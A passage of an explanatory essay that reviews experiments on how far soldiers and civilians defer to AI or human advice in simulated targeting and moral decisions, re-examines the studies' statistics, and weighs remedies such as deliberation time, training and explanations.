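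Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might be less susceptible to bad AI advice to harm than to bad advice to refrain from harm. Participants were still susceptible to both. If their first answers were split about equally between "ally" and "enemy", the published odds imply that they reversed roughly 52% of "ally" answers and 64% of "enemy" answers in the first experiment, and 62% and 72% in the second. By the same rough calculation, participants fired more than half of the time when they had first identified an ally and the robot called the target an enemy.

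## Do the results hold for soldiers and other tasks?

Neither of Holbrook and colleagues' two samples came from the military, and their task did not imitate military targeting. No other group appears to have published a replication. The evidence about soldiers therefore comes from different tasks, where results range from cadets rarely following wrong advice to cadets changing their answers about half the time.

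### Cadets identifying aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The public sample came from an experiment that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia.

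Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to judge a partly hidden aircraft. After their first answer, they usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and they could then keep or change their answer.

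The main analysis covers only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could work out the right answer from a guide to the three features.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted for differences between the groups) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
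| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are not directly comparable with the reversal rates of 58.3% and 67.3% in the drone experiments, because the denominators differ. The drone rates are shares of the trials in which the robot disagreed with the participant. Kahn and colleagues say they also counted only disagreements, but their count of 516 rounds for the cadets is close to the expected number of all easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet and there was nothing to reverse.

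The same problem affects the rejection of correct advice. The cadets supposedly rejected it 229 times, but the AI should have been right in only about 258 of the 516 rounds. If all 229 were real rejections, cadets must have started with the wrong answer in nearly nine out of ten of those 258 or so rounds, although they had been right 77% of the time in practice. Most of the 229 were probably cases where the cadet started with the right answer and kept it. The counts do not establish the paper's conclusion that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice.

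A fairer comparison with the drone task uses only the rounds with wrong advice. Even if participants had started with the right answer in just half of those rounds, the cadets would have given up about 17% of their right answers and the public about 36%, compared with roughly 53% in the first drone experiment. This gap is smaller than the gap between the published percentages, but it is still large, especially for the cadets.

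Unlike the drone experiments, this one also included a human adviser. People followed the AI about as often as they followed the human. Members of the public changed their answers in 12.1% of rounds with AI advice and 11.1% with human advice. For cadets, the figures were 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high, so the comparison between advisers is more useful than the rates themselves.

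Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets more careful, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. All the cadets had the training, and they differed from the public in other ways. They were better at the task, more likely to be men, more knowledgeable about AI and more sceptical of it. Among the public, people who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 points.

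The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice accuracy, sex, age, knowledge of AI and attitudes toward it. None of these factors predicted who followed wrong advice. The adjustment could not account for the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became widely used, or for the kind of person who chooses West Point and gets in.

### Israeli personnel approving strikes

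*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, seems to contradict the drone experiments more directly. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion".

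Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from the AI system. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

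Approving a strike is different from reversing one's own answer, because the Israeli participants did not first form a judgment that the AI then contradicted. Their decisions also depended on more than whether the intelligence was accurate, since a person can believe a target is real and still consider the strike wrong. According to a reader's summary on Schneier on Security, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

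The experiments measured aversion by comparing AI with human intelligence, so they cannot show whether participants trusted the AI too little or too much. Suppose people approve 70% of strikes recommended by human officers and 60% of those recommended by an AI. If half of the AI's targets are wrong, 60% may still be far too many. To find out, researchers would need to give participants some wrong recommendations and measure how many they catch.

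The Israeli and drone results may also reflect the same caution about killing. Drone participants gave up "enemy" answers more readily than "ally" answers, so they were more open to advice that would spare a target. A cautious person could defer to a machine that identifies a target as civilian and hesitate over one that recommends a strike. But caution cannot fully explain the results, because drone participants also often followed advice to fire.

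It is also uncertain how well a survey captures behaviour in war. A passage of *Black Box Warfare* quoted by another of the blog's readers mentions reports that many operators of Lavender, a system Israel used to recommend targets in Gaza, approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders decided how far to trust the system before any operator saw a target.

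### Moral choices without a right answer

Three Belgian experiments used a task closer to the drone simulation, but with more emphasis on moral conflict. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Adriana Salatino and three colleagues asked cadets to play drone operators deciding whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. The cadets worked without AI in one block of trials, with an aggressive AI in another and with a conservative AI in a third. The AI influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases. The cadets also said they felt less responsible for their decisions when working with either AI.

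A difficult case of this kind has no agreed right answer, so a cadet who moves towards the AI's answer has not necessarily made a mistake. The result does show that the AI influenced cadets, so whoever sets how aggressive an AI is may also shift the decisions of the people using it.

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested 36 cadets and officers on a similar task, with either 15 or 4 seconds for each decision. Participants attacked in 96% of cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2% where it clearly was not, and 60% of the morally difficult ones. The researchers had expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI, but the only significant effect they report on attack rates came from the type of case. Attack rates are a poor measure of reliance, however, because if an AI sometimes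 recommends attacking and sometimes holding back, people could follow it every time without changing their average attack rate.

*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint with a very similar task, measured reliance more directly by making some of the AI's suggestions obviously wrong. Cadets and officers became more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations when they had AI support. Time pressure did not make this worse. This is the closest military parallel to the drone result because it shows trained people making errors of commission in a simulated decision to kill.

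The 36 participants in the earlier experiment rated their responsibility at 69 with AI and 75 without it, on a scale from −100 to 100. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes the worry that the more soldiers can blame their technology when something goes wrong, the less care they may take to prevent it. The six-point drop is small, and nobody has shown that it leads to carelessness. In *Split-Second Decisions*, participants seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI made a mistake.

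*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) gave participants much longer to build a relationship with their adviser. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked on command-and-control exercises with either a robot assistant (41 cadets) or a human one (21 cadets). The cadets then faced a hypothetical war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with about six million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, with about four million.

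After the cadets chose, their assistant recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their choice. The share who changed was almost identical whether the assistant was a robot (49%) or a human (48%). The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About half of the 30 returned to their original choice.

Every cadet received advice, so the experiment cannot show how many would have changed their minds just from being asked again. The recommendations also drew attention to different moral considerations, which can be a reasonable basis for reconsidering a dilemma. Still, cadets who changed their answers and then changed them back within a few minutes did not hold firm views that only strong evidence could change.

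### Why the results differ

American cadets seldom followed wrong advice about aircraft, yet about half changed their answers to a moral dilemma after hearing a recommendation, so military training alone cannot explain the pattern. The two measures are not equivalent, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the task matters at least as much as who does it.

Whether people can check the advice is an important feature of the task. The West Point participants could compare an aircraft with a guide, while the drone participants could check the robot's advice only against their memory, and the cadets in the moral dilemma had no answer to look up. The low error rate in the aircraft task fits the idea that being able to check advice reduces errors. But in *Split-Second Decisions*, AI support increased errors even when the recommendations were obviously wrong, which suggests that being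 able to see a mistake helps only if people look for it.

Feedback may matter too. West Point participants learned during practice how good they were at the task, while drone participants never found out. A cadet who had just got four out of five aircraft right had a reason to stand by an answer. The public did little better than guessing in practice, so they had more reason to listen to advice, and they did listen more. But practice accuracy did not predict which participants followed wrong advice, which weakens this explanation.

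Outside the laboratory, feedback can also increase reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen a system identify hundreds of targets correctly may stop checking before it makes a mistake. The drone experiments gave no feedback, so they provide little evidence about this danger.

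The military studies also don't suggest that machines sway people more than other people do. AI and human advice had similar effects on the West Point participants and on the cadets given the moral dilemma, and the Israeli personnel preferred human intelligence. Drone participants might therefore have deferred just as often to a human partner who claimed to have seen a different symbol.

Running the original drone task with soldiers would help separate these explanations. Researchers could give half the participants feedback on their accuracy during practice, and let half of each group look at the symbol again before their final answer. If soldiers and civilians reversed their answers equally often under the same conditions, the task would be the more likely cause of the differences between studies.

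### Remedies

The evidence for the period of deliberation that Holbrook and colleagues propose as a remedy is weak. West Point participants had at most 10 seconds to study each aircraft, yet they reversed their decisions less often than drone participants, who had unlimited time. Extra time helps when people have something to examine. In an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, described by Salatino and colleagues, people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions caught more of an automated adviser's errors with 25 seconds to decide than with 12. In the drone task, extra time could only have given participants longer to think about their fading memory of what they had seen.

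Another option, which none of these experiments tested, is to show advice only when a person asks for it. People who feel sure of an answer would have little reason to ask, so this would protect those answers. But people as unsure as the drone participants would probably ask often. Advice on request could also do harm when the system is good. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot it down.

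Training has more support, although nobody in these studies was assigned to receive it. The most encouraging result is that cadets paid attention to how an adviser was described. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The comparable members of the public barely distinguished between the two. Paying attention to the description did not help the cadets in the experiment because it had no connection with the accuracy of the advice, but the same habit should help with a real system and honest test results.

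General lessons about AI may be less useful. Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias in their nine-country sample followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are prone to overconfidence. A short course could in principle leave soldiers with just enough knowledge to be overconfident. But in the comparison with West Point, knowledge of AI did not predict errors in either direction. Participants in the drone study also could not have worked out from general knowledge of AI that this particular robot was guessing. To judge a system's reliability, people need a record of how often it has been right on the kind of target in front of them.

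Explanations closed the gap between AI and human intelligence in the Israeli experiments, and the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* reports that they led to more thoughtful evaluation. Making people more willing to accept the AI's recommendations helps if the recommendations are good but could lead to deaths if they are bad, and closing the gap does not show that participants became better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the best measures encourage people to verify the advice independently, while explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. A useful explanation would point to evidence that the operator can inspect, such as the images used to make an identification.

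This is a problem for rules that rely on a person to approve each strike. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran, or one every 86 seconds, partly thanks to AI, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). Many people may have shared the work. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics raised this concern at a hearing in Washington in September. Requiring human approval does not ensure that the person has time to check a target, or has any evidence apart from the system's output. Without both, that person is in much the same position as a participant in the drone experiments.
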